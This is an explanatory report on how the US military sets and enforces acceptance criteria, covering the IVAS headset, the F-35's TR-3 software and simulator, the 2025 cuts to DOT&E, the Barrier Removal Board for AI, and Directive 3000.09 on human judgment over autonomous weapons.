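In May and June 2022, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also completed three live-fire exercises with both sets of equipment, by day and by night. DOT&E reported that the company was more successful in its missions with the current equipment. In the live-fire exercise for pairs, soldiers hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly.

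The mission result alone would be weak evidence, because there were only three missions and the soldiers had far more practice with their old goggles. The shooting results are more persuasive because the same soldiers fired with both sets of equipment. Survey responses supported the shooting results, with soldiers complaining of poor vision in low light, a cumbersome design, difficulty shooting and an inability to tell friend from foe.

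Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain, nausea or neck strain. More than 80 percent of those with discomfort had symptoms within three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). If both figures describe the same group, at least two soldiers in five had symptoms within three hours of putting on a device meant for three-day missions. Janes reported that the restricted edition of DOT&E's 2021 report had already recorded headaches, nausea and neck strain.

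IVAS had a threshold for reliability but none for soldier acceptance. In March 2022 a late prototype met the required average time between "system aborts", the failures that put the whole system out of action. In the operational test three months later, IVAS 1.0 did worse on the same measure. The average time between failures of essential functions had not improved over three successive versions.

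DOT&E's director, Nickolas Guertin, urged the Army to "prioritize improvements" before wider fielding but did not call the headset a failure, according to Federal Times (2022). His office never judged whether IVAS 1.0 was effective and suitable. It explained in its fiscal 2023 report that the version tested did not represent the one the Army planned to produce in quantity, by then a redesigned headset called IVAS 1.2.

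### From redesign to storage

The Army decided to split its first 10,000 headsets between version 1.0 and version 1.1, which had a better low-light sensor, and to give version 1.2 a new shape. Microsoft delivered the first 20 prototypes of 1.2 in July 2023 (Shear, 2023, *Army accepts prototypes of the most advanced version of IVAS*). In August 2024, two infantry squads tried it in a test meant to show, among other things, whether its night sensors met their thresholds. The House Armed Services Committee still wanted to know the criteria for success and told the Army's acquisition chief to brief it on them (Defense Daily, *HASC Wants Specifics On IVAS 1.2 Success Criteria*). The largest trial was to follow in spring 2025, when a battalion of the 4th Infantry Division would use the headset in the field (Army Times, 2024).

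In February 2025 Microsoft asked to transfer its contract to Anduril, a defence technology company. The Army approved the transfer in April, cancelled the operational assessment and, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, gave up plans to test, produce or field any version of IVAS. An Army spokesperson later told Task & Purpose that version 1.2 had improved low-light vision and reliability "sufficiently" but cost too much to produce at scale (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army had requested $255 million for 3,162 of these headsets in fiscal 2025, or about $81,000 each.

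GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, was more critical of version 1.2. It found that the redesign had not adequately fixed the headset's weight or poor low-light vision, and that users considered the headset less useful than the equipment they already had. The cancelled assessment might have settled this disagreement.

Under the successor programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, Anduril won a $159 million award in September 2025 to develop prototypes, as Seck (2026) reported in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*. The company had not produced one by June 2026. Meanwhile, brigades are to use the roughly 400 version 1.2 headsets and give feedback for the new design. GAO approves of this plan but mentions no minimum level of acceptance. Ambitions for such devices have grown. In October 2026 the head of Rivet, a startup that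 makes smart glasses for soldiers, described a future in which a soldier commands an AI agent that in turn commands robots and drones, according to Terrill (2026) in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*.

### Did the missing threshold matter?

The audit suggests that a minimum level of acceptance could have prevented the waste. The order of events partly supports this. The Pentagon authorised 10,000 headsets before the first comparative events. After the poor results of 2022, the Army produced version 1.1 in fiscal 2024 and never put that version through an operational test. Army officials told Task & Purpose that they decided against fielding the headsets only after the procurement was complete. A binding minimum would have forced them to make that decision sooner.

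Even if the Army had required most soldiers to respond favourably in surveys, IVAS would probably have passed in March 2019. Such a threshold would not have made the technology ready either. In 2020 GAO called the schedule aggressive and counted 15 critical technologies that the headset depended on. The Pentagon's research and engineering office rated the technology risk as high, although the Army's engineers considered the technology mature. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general, told a House hearing in June 2026 that fast-moving requirements had led the programme to adopt immature technologies, which caused redesigns and delays.

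The opposite explanation, that working without a threshold gave an immature product time to improve, has some merit. The second prototype added GPS, radios and low-light cameras, and an early threshold might have ended the project before anyone learned what soldiers found useful. But the main complaints persisted. DOT&E recommended better low-light cameras in its fiscal 2020 report, and soldiers were still complaining about the cameras in 2022. GAO fully credited the programme for collecting feedback but faulted it for not using that feedback adequately in the design.

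The missing threshold probably did little harm while the Army was buying prototypes by the hundred, but much more once it was ordering thousands. The Army's own defence supports this. If soldiers' feedback was only for choosing between features, as it argued, the production decision needed another criterion, and the Army went ahead before a comparison with existing equipment could provide one.

### What a usable threshold would have needed

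To turn "acceptable to soldiers" into an acceptance criterion, the Army would have had to name the users, because the 82nd Airborne and the Rangers disagreed about the same prototype in testing. It would also have had to name the task, because the headset helped most in daylight, while programme officials expected soldiers to use the first version mainly at night. Testers would have had to compare the headset with the night-vision goggles and other devices that soldiers already carried. They would also have had to give soldiers enough training to answer the Army's point about familiarity, and enough hours of wear for headaches and neck strain to appear.

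An invented acceptance criterion might read: "After four weeks' training, an infantry company of 120 completes two similar 72-hour missions, mostly at night. Each soldier uses the headset on one mission and current equipment on the other, and half the company uses the headset first. The Army orders the headset only if at least 70 soldiers would choose it for their next mission and the company hits at least as many targets with it as with current equipment." The second condition matters because how much soldiers like equipment, or trust an autonomous system, does not show how well they perform with it.

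The figure of 70 allows for chance. If soldiers in general were evenly split between the headset and their old equipment, 70 or more out of 120 would choose the headset only about 4 percent of the time. If 60 percent of soldiers in general preferred it, it would pass about two times in three. A trial with two squads of nine, the size of the August 2024 trial, would have to require 13 votes out of 18 for similar protection against a lucky result, and the headset that 60 percent preferred would then pass only about one time in five. These odds assume that soldiers decide independently, which is unlikely in a squad that has just spent three days together.

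## Ready for combat: the F-35's software and its simulator

The Army ordered thousands of IVAS headsets without deciding how many soldiers had to accept them. The F-35 programme had stricter rules. In 2013 DOT&E approved the plan for the fighter's operational test, and the law barred full-rate production until that test was complete. But the test did not end until September 2023, and by then Lockheed Martin had built more than 900 aircraft, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

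The F-35 is a stealth fighter that comes in three versions, for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. The United States plans to buy 2,470 of them. Pilots depend on software to run the sensors, display threats and release weapons, so a software fault can keep a mechanically sound aircraft out of combat.

### Threats that no test range could supply

Between 2018 and 2021, testers flew up to eight F-35s at a time on open-air ranges. They practised missions from close support of troops to attacks on air defences, with emulators imitating enemy radar signals. According to DOT&E, the ranges could not reproduce some modern threats, or enough of them at once. A fighter that evades a few emulated radars might still be shot down by a dense network of newer ones.

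The remaining 64 trials therefore had to take place in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), a simulator at a naval air station in Maryland where pilots fly against computer-generated aircraft and missiles. Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, has flown it against J-20s, China's stealth fighter, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026). DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023 lists 11 trials of defence against aircraft and 22 of defence against cruise missiles. In the other 31, pilots had to fight enemy aircraft, bomb ground targets and destroy air defences on the same mission. The 64 trials made up 42 percent of the mission trials the test required.

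The simulator was originally due in 2017 (Trimble, 2023, *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*). Technical problems and the pandemic delayed it. It was still not ready in January 2023, when DOT&E considered even a late August finish "at risk" (Navy Times, 2023). Pilots completed the last trial on 21 September (Military Times, 2023).

Production continued while the simulator was delayed. By the end of that month, production for the US services had reached 628 aircraft. This was about a quarter of the planned total, whereas low-rate production in many programmes covers only a tenth. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, after nearly 13 years and 15 production batches. A bad test result could still have led to repairs or a smaller total purchase, but it would have come too late to affect the decision to buy the first 600 aircraft.

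### Accepting the simulator

Before the trials could count, officials had to decide whether to trust the simulator's results, so they needed acceptance criteria for the simulator itself. The Pentagon divides this assessment into verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the simulator does what its designers intended. Validation compares its results with real ones, such as measurements from test flights. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is good enough for a particular use.

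The services' operational test agencies recommended accreditation, and on 1 September 2023 the F-35's executive committee accredited the simulator for this test, "with limitations". The F-35 Joint Program Office, which runs the programme, certified the simulator as ready although 65 deficiencies against its requirements remained open. They affected the model of the F-35, the simulated battlefield and the models of other friendly and enemy systems. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds, judged that the testing would be adequate and approved the trials. After the last trial, the Air Force's operational test centre, AFOTEC, announced that it had finalised the accreditation.

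It can be reasonable to accept a simulator with 65 known faults, since some may have no bearing on the trials. But the number of faults is a poor guide to their effect. Suppose F-35s had to succeed in 80 percent of simulated missions, and succeeded in 58 of 64. If the simulator were faithful, this would be strong evidence that they met the requirement, because a force with a true success rate of 80 percent would score that high only about 2 percent of the time. Now suppose the simulator gives one enemy missile too short a range, and eight of the successes would have been failures with the correct range. The score would then be 50 out of 64, or 78 percent, below the requirement. As with the drone's desert flights, more trials in the same simulator would not reveal the error.

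The simulator is also hardest to validate where it is most useful. Engineers can compare simulated flights with real ones against the emulators on a US range, but they have no real flights against a dense network of foreign missiles. To simulate those flights, they rely on intelligence about the enemy's equipment and assume that a model that is accurate for the range will also be accurate in war. Judging the F-35 only against the threats available on the ranges would have left out some of the most dangerous ones.

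An accreditation covers only one version of a model, just as a test of an AI model covers only the version before retraining. The F-35 model used in the 2023 trials has a version number matching software that testers had flown in 2018 and 2019. Engineers could therefore compare simulated flights with real ones, but the services had since moved to newer software. DOT&E expected the next model to be accredited in fiscal 2026. A year later, in *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026, it expected accreditation in fiscal 2027. It also called the number of later model updates under contract unacceptably small. The programme office says it will order more.

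The Army has had similar trouble with its network for linking air-defence radars and launchers. According to DOT&E, problems with the simulation tools delayed the start of a test in 2025. The Army's test command accredited the tools before the test began, but some faults remained. The Army had to schedule a retest, which postponed DOT&E's assessment until at least early 2026.

DOT&E's February 2024 report on whether the F-35 was effective and suitable is classified, so the public does not know what it concluded. The published figures on suitability were poor. In the year to September 2023, US F-35s were available for at least one type of mission 51 percent of the time, against a goal of 65 percent, and only 30 percent of the fleet could perform every mission assigned to it.

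### Aircraft that could train but not fight

The verdict applied to F-35s with older electronics. When the Pentagon approved full-rate production, the factory was already building a newer version, which the services were refusing to accept.

The new version of the F-35 has Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion upgrade that includes a new main computer, more memory and new cockpit displays. TR-3 is the basis for Block 4, a larger set of improvements to weapons, radar and electronic warfare. The first TR-3 software was meant only to run the capabilities of existing F-35s on the new hardware. Lockheed Martin planned to deliver the first of these aircraft in July 2023.

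Flight testing began only that January, and by the end of September the programme had completed 32 of 205 planned flights. Test pilots found that the software did not start up reliably, and the radar and cockpit displays had faults, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). The services would not accept the aircraft until the programme had resolved the problems well enough to complete developmental testing. Lockheed Martin kept building the jets and parked them at its own facilities.

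In July 2024 the services, the programme office and Lockheed Martin agreed to lower the standard and let the company deliver aircraft with a truncated version of the software. The programme had stabilised this version by disabling combat functions that older F-35s already had. The Air Force took the first two aircraft that month, with interim software that let pilots train in them. A later version offered "robust combat training capability", according to a joint statement quoted by Janes, but the aircraft still could not be used in combat.

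| Date | Standard for a new aircraft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (planned) | Existing F-35 capabilities on new hardware | Services refused delivery for a year |
| July 2024 | Training flights, with some combat functions disabled | Services began accepting aircraft |
| 2026 (planned) | Combat capability | Not met by June 2026 |

The government withheld about $5 million per aircraft, to be released in parts as Lockheed Martin met conditions such as showing that the weapons worked and completing the new processor. By September 2024 the government had accepted 36 aircraft under the deal (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*). By May 2025 it had accepted 174, so the withheld money would total about $870 million before any releases.

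Though large, that sum is a small share of the price. DoD's estimate of procurement costs works out to about $160 million per aircraft, including spares and support equipment. Other parts of the contracts gave Lockheed Martin weaker incentives to hurry. GAO found that the company could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of its fee for on-time delivery.

The interim standard did not require an operational test. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024, nobody knew how limited the accepted aircraft would be in combat, or when the programme would test and restore the missing functions.

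### The case for taking them early

Programme officials told GAO that it was too risky to leave potentially more than 100 fighters parked at the contractor's facilities, where many could be damaged at once. Accepting them gave the services aircraft for training while Lockheed Martin worked on the software. Representative Rob Wittman said in Breaking Defense (2024) that the services could then convert older training jets for combat. He called the arrangement a normal part of upgrading software and expected the new aircraft to be ready for combat in 12 to 16 months.

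The services had refused delivery of the aircraft for a year, with far more than $5 million per jet at stake, and the software was still unstable. If more pressure could not speed up the work, it made sense to get some use out of the aircraft that already existed.

DOT&E mainly objected that the programme had not adequately planned to test the new version before delivering it to units. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E estimated that full operational testing would begin about two years after the first deliveries. By the end of September 2025 the services had 158 TR-3 aircraft, about a fifth of all US F-35s, and testers had not completed any dedicated operational tests of the production version. (GAO's higher figure for May appears to include aircraft for other countries.) The programme office had designated two successive versions of the software unsuitable for such testing.

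The testers were also short of aircraft. They need eight fully equipped F-35s for most missions, which means preparing about 12, because some are always out of service. Every new configuration requires more modifications and recording equipment, and the programme had not provided them in time.

Even the claim that the software has become stable is hard to check. When an F-35's mission systems misbehave, the pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system does not log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them, so many never entered the records. DOT&E concluded that the F-35's reliability figures do not accurately reflect this instability, and recommended automatic recording. This problem differs from the one with the minehunting vehicle, where the Navy and DOT&E argued over which failures to count.

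As deliveries resumed, General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, warned, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over" (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*). In March 2026, DOT&E reported that the US services had not yet received any combat-capable TR-3 aircraft. In June, nearly two years after the first deliveries and well past the 12 to 16 months that Wittman had expected, the new jets still could not fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

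### What happens to the postponed standard

The programme wants to avoid such delays by releasing software on a fixed timetable instead of waiting until each version is complete. Masiello (2026), who leads the programme, told senators in *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* that software complexity had for years "outpaced available integration and test capacity". He also said that the programme had delivered seven Block 4 capabilities in the previous year's upgrade and planned to deliver six more that summer. DOT&E, however, had reported that no new combat capability reached the field in fiscal 2025. Both statements can be true if the upgrade came after September 2025, or if Masiello was counting capabilities that DOT&E did not consider fielded.

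The software for the older F-35s shows the risks of both approaches. One version came out on schedule in May 2022 but without all its planned capabilities. The next was planned for March 2023 after three rounds of revision, but by the end of fiscal 2025 it had gone through at least 13 and the programme still had not released it. A fixed timetable would probably prevent another wait like this, but a programme can meet its dates by moving unfinished functions to a later release.

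A buyer can reasonably split a criterion into a lower standard now and a higher one later if the product is useful at the lower standard and the higher one comes with a date, a test and a penalty. The TR-3 jets were useful for training, and the withheld payments were a penalty of sorts. But the date for combat capability kept moving, and operational testing had to wait for software good enough to test. The buyer also gave up its strongest leverage, the power to refuse the aircraft, when it accepted the lower standard.

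GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that US F-35s could perform all their missions 38 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 and 25 percent of the time in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline partly to new aircraft that the service had accepted with unfinished software, although corrosion and shortages of spare parts also contributed.

The services have since accepted aircraft with missing hardware too. Masiello confirmed to the senators that the government had taken six F-35s for the Marine Corps without radars because the Marines were waiting for a new model. Kelly assumed that they could not count as fully mission capable, and Masiello replied, "I don't think I would count them as fully mission capable."

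## Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office and the power to waive tests

The F-35's operational test ended years late, but the Pentagon could not drop it because the law requires one. Many other tests are required only by Pentagon policy, which senior officials can waive. A test can also go ahead without independent review of its plan or results. Waived tests and tests without independent review both became more likely in 2025 and 2026, when the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office, DOT&E, and set up a board to waive requirements that slow the adoption of AI.

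According to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, DOT&E oversees operational testing for all major defence acquisition programmes, meaning those above certain cost thresholds. The director or the Secretary of Defense can designate other programmes as major. By law, DOT&E must approve a major programme's operational test plan. A smaller programme may still get a thorough test from its own service, but DOT&E does not have to look at it.

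### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), left the office with 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. Hegseth put its senior civilian leaders on leave and chose a Navy testing official, Carroll Quade, to perform the director's duties. He gave contracting officers seven days to end the contracts that supplied DOT&E with outside staff. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

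Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The memorandum does not include the calculation behind that figure. Salaries can account for only a small part of it, since $300 million divided by the 96 lost posts is more than $3 million each. The claim of redundancy has some basis, because the services' own test agencies already conduct operational tests. But DOT&E can reach a different result from the same test, as it did when it counted the minehunting vehicle's failures.

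The size of the cut depends on which posts or staff are counted. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The order removed 76 percent of the authorised posts. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 staff, 12 of them military, and called the cut "more than 50%". The official's percentage is lower partly because it includes military staff, who were not cut.

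DOT&E later regained some posts, reaching 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times (2026). By January 2026, the group that assesses cyber security had nine of its original ten posts, but the land warfare group had five of its original 19. The naval warfare group had dropped from 15 posts to six, then risen to eight.

### What GAO found

GAO audited the reorganisation between January and June 2026, comparing staffing data from before and after the order, reading documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, and interviewing officials at DOT&E and elsewhere in the Pentagon. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular weapon programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The office lacked expertise in some areas, including electronic warfare.

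When contractor support ended, action officers also lost access for about two months to the central store of the Pentagon's raw test data, which the Institute for Defense Analyses manages. Without that data, DOT&E can read a service's summary of a test but cannot easily count the failures again or check which test hours the service left out.

The office lost standing as well as staff. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the civil service, and were roughly equal in rank to two-star generals. Hegseth's order eliminated those posts, and DOT&E gave the deputies' work to lower-ranking action officers on top of their existing jobs. These officers may find it harder than the deputies did to tell a general that a test is inadequate.

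A rough calculation supports the complaints about workload. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E had 265 programmes on its oversight list, or about two for each of its 126 authorised civilian posts. With 173 programmes and 30 posts, it had nearly six programmes per post, and it still had almost four after the office recovered to 45 posts. These figures count administrative staff, so the load on each action officer was higher.

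The evidence about consequences is weaker. Action officers warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, but GAO did not identify any that had. The officers also had an interest in defending their office. But undocumented shortfalls are hard for auditors to find, and one year is a short time in weapons development.

### The oversight list and the fast track

According to GAO, the oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024 and fell to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO's yearly figures show that 173 was the total after the removals, although Breaking Defense gave it as the total before them. POGO, counting only programmes whose operational testing DOT&E oversees, reports a drop from 251 to 152.

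The reorganisation does not explain the whole drop. GAO found that DOT&E removed some programmes from the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled by the Pentagon. In other cases DOT&E decided that its oversight was no longer necessary, and a shortage of staff could have influenced those decisions. According to POGO, the Next Generation Squad Weapon programme, which includes the Army's new XM7 rifle, lost operational test oversight. DOT&E shortened the list on the day of the Senate confirmation hearing for its next director, Amy Henninger. At the hearing, she declined to promise to honour congressional requests to oversee particular programmes.

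Fast-track programmes mostly escape DOT&E altogether. As of February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, the route the Army used for IVAS. Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The law does not explicitly place these programmes under DOT&E, and action officers told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. (Live-fire tests check how well a weapon destroys its target, or how well a vehicle and its crew survive being hit.)

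Some of the other 95 or so programmes may be small prototypes that need little outside scrutiny, and their services may test them well. But outside scrutiny can still be useful, since the public learned from DOT&E of the headset's poor results in 2022.

### Congress and the missing reports

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress responded to the cuts by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. It also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. DOT&E had not delivered the report by May 2026. GAO made no formal recommendations in its June report, but it asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, and whether DOT&E's director has enough authority over staffing.

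On 30 July 2026, according to POGO, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, but the files were still at their old addresses on 17 August. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the office had pulled all its public reports from the site. Viewing DOT&E's current oversight list now requires a government access card. The Pentagon described the removal as a measure to strengthen operational security. POGO argues that this cannot override the laws that require an unclassified annual report and public access to it online.

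Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. In their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), they also asked what analysis supports the $300 million figure and whether the services or defence companies helped decide which programmes to remove from the list.

The next defence authorisation bill may change the office again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors. The House passed the bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate voted against bringing its own version to the floor. By mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, according to POGO (2026).

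### The Barrier Removal Board

In the AI strategy it issued on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. It tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also orders the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and said it could take other obstacles to the Deputy Secretary.

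Statutory requirements are set in law by Congress, and only Congress can remove them. All other requirements come from regulations, directives, instructions and manuals. The strategy doesn't say which of these the board may waive, but a plain reading of its wording gives the following results.

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| A major weapon completes its initial operational test before full-rate production | Law | No |
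| DOT&E approves the operational test plan of a major programme | Law | No |
| DOT&E reports to Congress before full-rate production of a major weapon | Law | No |
| Testers and users check that draft requirements are measurable | DoD instruction | Probably |
| Programme managers set triggers for repeating an evaluation | DoD instruction | Probably |
| The test plan links each decision to measures and criteria | DoD manual | Probably |

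The laws in the table protect tests of fighters and warships better than tests of AI. A new fighter easily exceeds the cost threshold for a major programme, but an image classifier added to an existing drone may cost far less. The board can probably waive the rules most likely to apply to the classifier, including those for turning a vague word into a criterion. The strategy also leaves open whether the board could set aside rules that bind the whole government, such as the FAR's rules on accepting goods.

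Waivers can be sensible, for example when a programme would otherwise have to repeat a security review that another part of the Pentagon has already done. But as the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman pointed out to WashingtonExec (2026), the strategy names no compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace the ones the board waives. If the board waived a drone's test over snow, a compensating control might limit the drone to desert missions until someone had done the test.

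The board is also part of the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who, according to GAO, oversees developmental testing and sets policy for it across the Pentagon. The same office can therefore write a testing rule and waive it.

The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or the reasons for them, so it is hard to tell how the board has used its power. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) credit the Pentagon with removing barriers that should have gone long ago, but they do not identify any requirement that the board waived. They also report that, even with fewer barriers, the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

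The strategy offers a partial substitute for formal testing. It calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try an AI system, give feedback within days and receive frequent updates. This could reveal faults that a single large test would miss, especially in software that changes often. But the Pentagon would still need a minimum standard for the feedback, and IVAS had no such standard.

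In June 2026 a presidential memorandum on national security called for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not make any office responsible for ensuring these qualities or direct funding for the work. Someone would still have to choose measures and thresholds for each of the four qualities.

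### The case for faster testing

Critics of the Pentagon's slowness have good evidence. GAO reported in June 2025 that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from about ten years for a similar group in 2019. The Senate Appropriations Committee also criticises the "lagging pace of acquisitions" in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Soldiers can die while they wait for equipment that works. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept a greater chance of buying something that disappoints so that troops are less likely to go into battle without what they need.

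An invented example shows when this argument holds. A force loses ten soldiers a month to enemy drones. A new jammer would cut the losses to four a month if it works. If it doesn't, soldiers who rely on it would take more risks, and the losses would rise to 16. The table gives the expected deaths over a year, assuming a test always gives the right answer and the army withdraws a jammer that fails. Without a jammer, the force would lose 120 soldiers.

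| Policy | Jammer is 80% likely to work | Jammer is 50% likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Field it at once and never test it | 77 | 120 |
| Test it for six months, then field it | 91 | 102 |
| Field it at once and test it for the first six months | 70 | 102 |
| Test it for one month, then field it | 67 | 87 |

If the jammer will probably work, waiting six months for a test leads to more expected deaths than never testing it. The one-month test leads to fewer deaths than either policy in both columns, but a shorter test usually has fewer trials and misses more faults. If the one-month test passed half of the faulty jammers, expected deaths would rise to 74 and 104, which is still fewer than with no test but slightly more than with the six-month test in the second column.

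The result depends heavily on the probability that the jammer works, which has to be estimated before the test. The programme's managers often make that estimate, and GAO found that managers regularly make optimistic assumptions about how their weapons will perform in tests. Fielding first and testing afterwards also looks good in the table, but only if the later test happens promptly, which it did not for the F-35's TR-3 upgrade.

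GAO's proposals in December 2025 were mostly about testing earlier. GAO regards the test as "the canary in the coal mine", a warning of trouble that began with an unrealistic plan, although programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing. It recommended involving testers when a programme first writes its acquisition strategy, testing in repeated small rounds, asking users for feedback throughout and using digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system that engineers update with real data. GAO found little of this in the policies for major and fast-track programmes, which account for most spending on weapons.

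DOT&E also wanted to move faster before the cuts, and its April 2023 plan included a goal to "accelerate the delivery of weapons that work". Pentagon policy already encourages integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan together and share their data. If developmental test flights include realistic conditions and typical users, some of the results can count towards the operational evaluation, and the final test can be smaller. However, the conditions and scoring have to suit both purposes, and in the minehunting vehicle's shore-based tests they did not.

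More testing capacity would also help. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test hubs and a central record of test facilities across the country, including those at universities and companies. This could shorten the wait for a test range without removing any tests.

The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had issued a reform order in November 2025, after GAO sent it a draft of the report. The order called for modern test facilities and a more adaptable approach, but also for less test oversight. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon and the services had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

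## Appropriate human judgment: the directive on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Because it is a directive and not a law, the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it without a vote in Congress. It covers weapons from design to use in combat. It contains no numerical thresholds, so officials have to work out what its words require for each weapon.

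Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the first version of the directive, which dates from 2012. His *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) describes the January 2023 revision as the first major update.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it needs no further input to fire. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator chooses the individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than enemy tanks in general. The hypothetical drone that identifies vehicles is unarmed, so the directive doesn't apply to it. If the army added a warhead and let the drone strike any tank it found in a valley, the drone would become an autonomous weapon.

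Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. In each review, the officials have a list of seven things to verify. Experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the revised directive had turned an amorphous process into a clear procedure without adding major new limits.

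### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or provide a scale of levels. It also leaves open whether the judgment of the commander who launches a weapon matters more than that of the operator who watches it attack hours later.

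*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive's requirement for human judgment does not demand manual control. A human has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Yet a Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and much of it is a procedure for approving weapons that fire without further human input.

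Before development, the reviewers verify that the design would allow appropriate judgment. Before fielding, they verify that the weapon's controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow it, which implies some kind of test. But operators may not exercise the judgment a weapon allows, so a tester would do better to measure what they do.

Suppose a system recommends 40 targets to an operator, 30 correct and ten wrong. An operator who approves all 40 adds nothing to the system's recommendations. Another operator approves 29 of the correct targets and two of the wrong ones. The gap between this operator's approval rates, 97 percent for correct targets and 20 percent for wrong ones, is a rough measure of judgment. A test that includes only correct recommendations would show little difference between the two operators.

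That measure doesn't suit a weapon that searches for targets for hours after launch. A commander who cannot predict such a weapon's behaviour has little basis for deciding where to send it, so testers could give commanders 20 scenarios, have them predict what the weapon will attack, and compare the predictions with what it does.

### "Function as anticipated"

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries. It does not specify how much confidence is sufficient, whose expectations the weapon must meet, or how long the adversary has to adapt. The time allowed for adaptation can determine the test result. Suppose the armed drone identifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly on its first day against a team of soldiers playing the enemy. The soldiers learn what confuses it, and its score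 falls to 88, 74 and then 71 percent over the next three days. A one-day test gives a score of 95 percent and a four-day test gives an average of 82, but the force using the drone will probably see accuracy closer to 71.

A related clause is easier to test. It requires the weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Testers can mark out an area, set a time limit, place targets the weapon would normally attack just outside the area, and count the violations.

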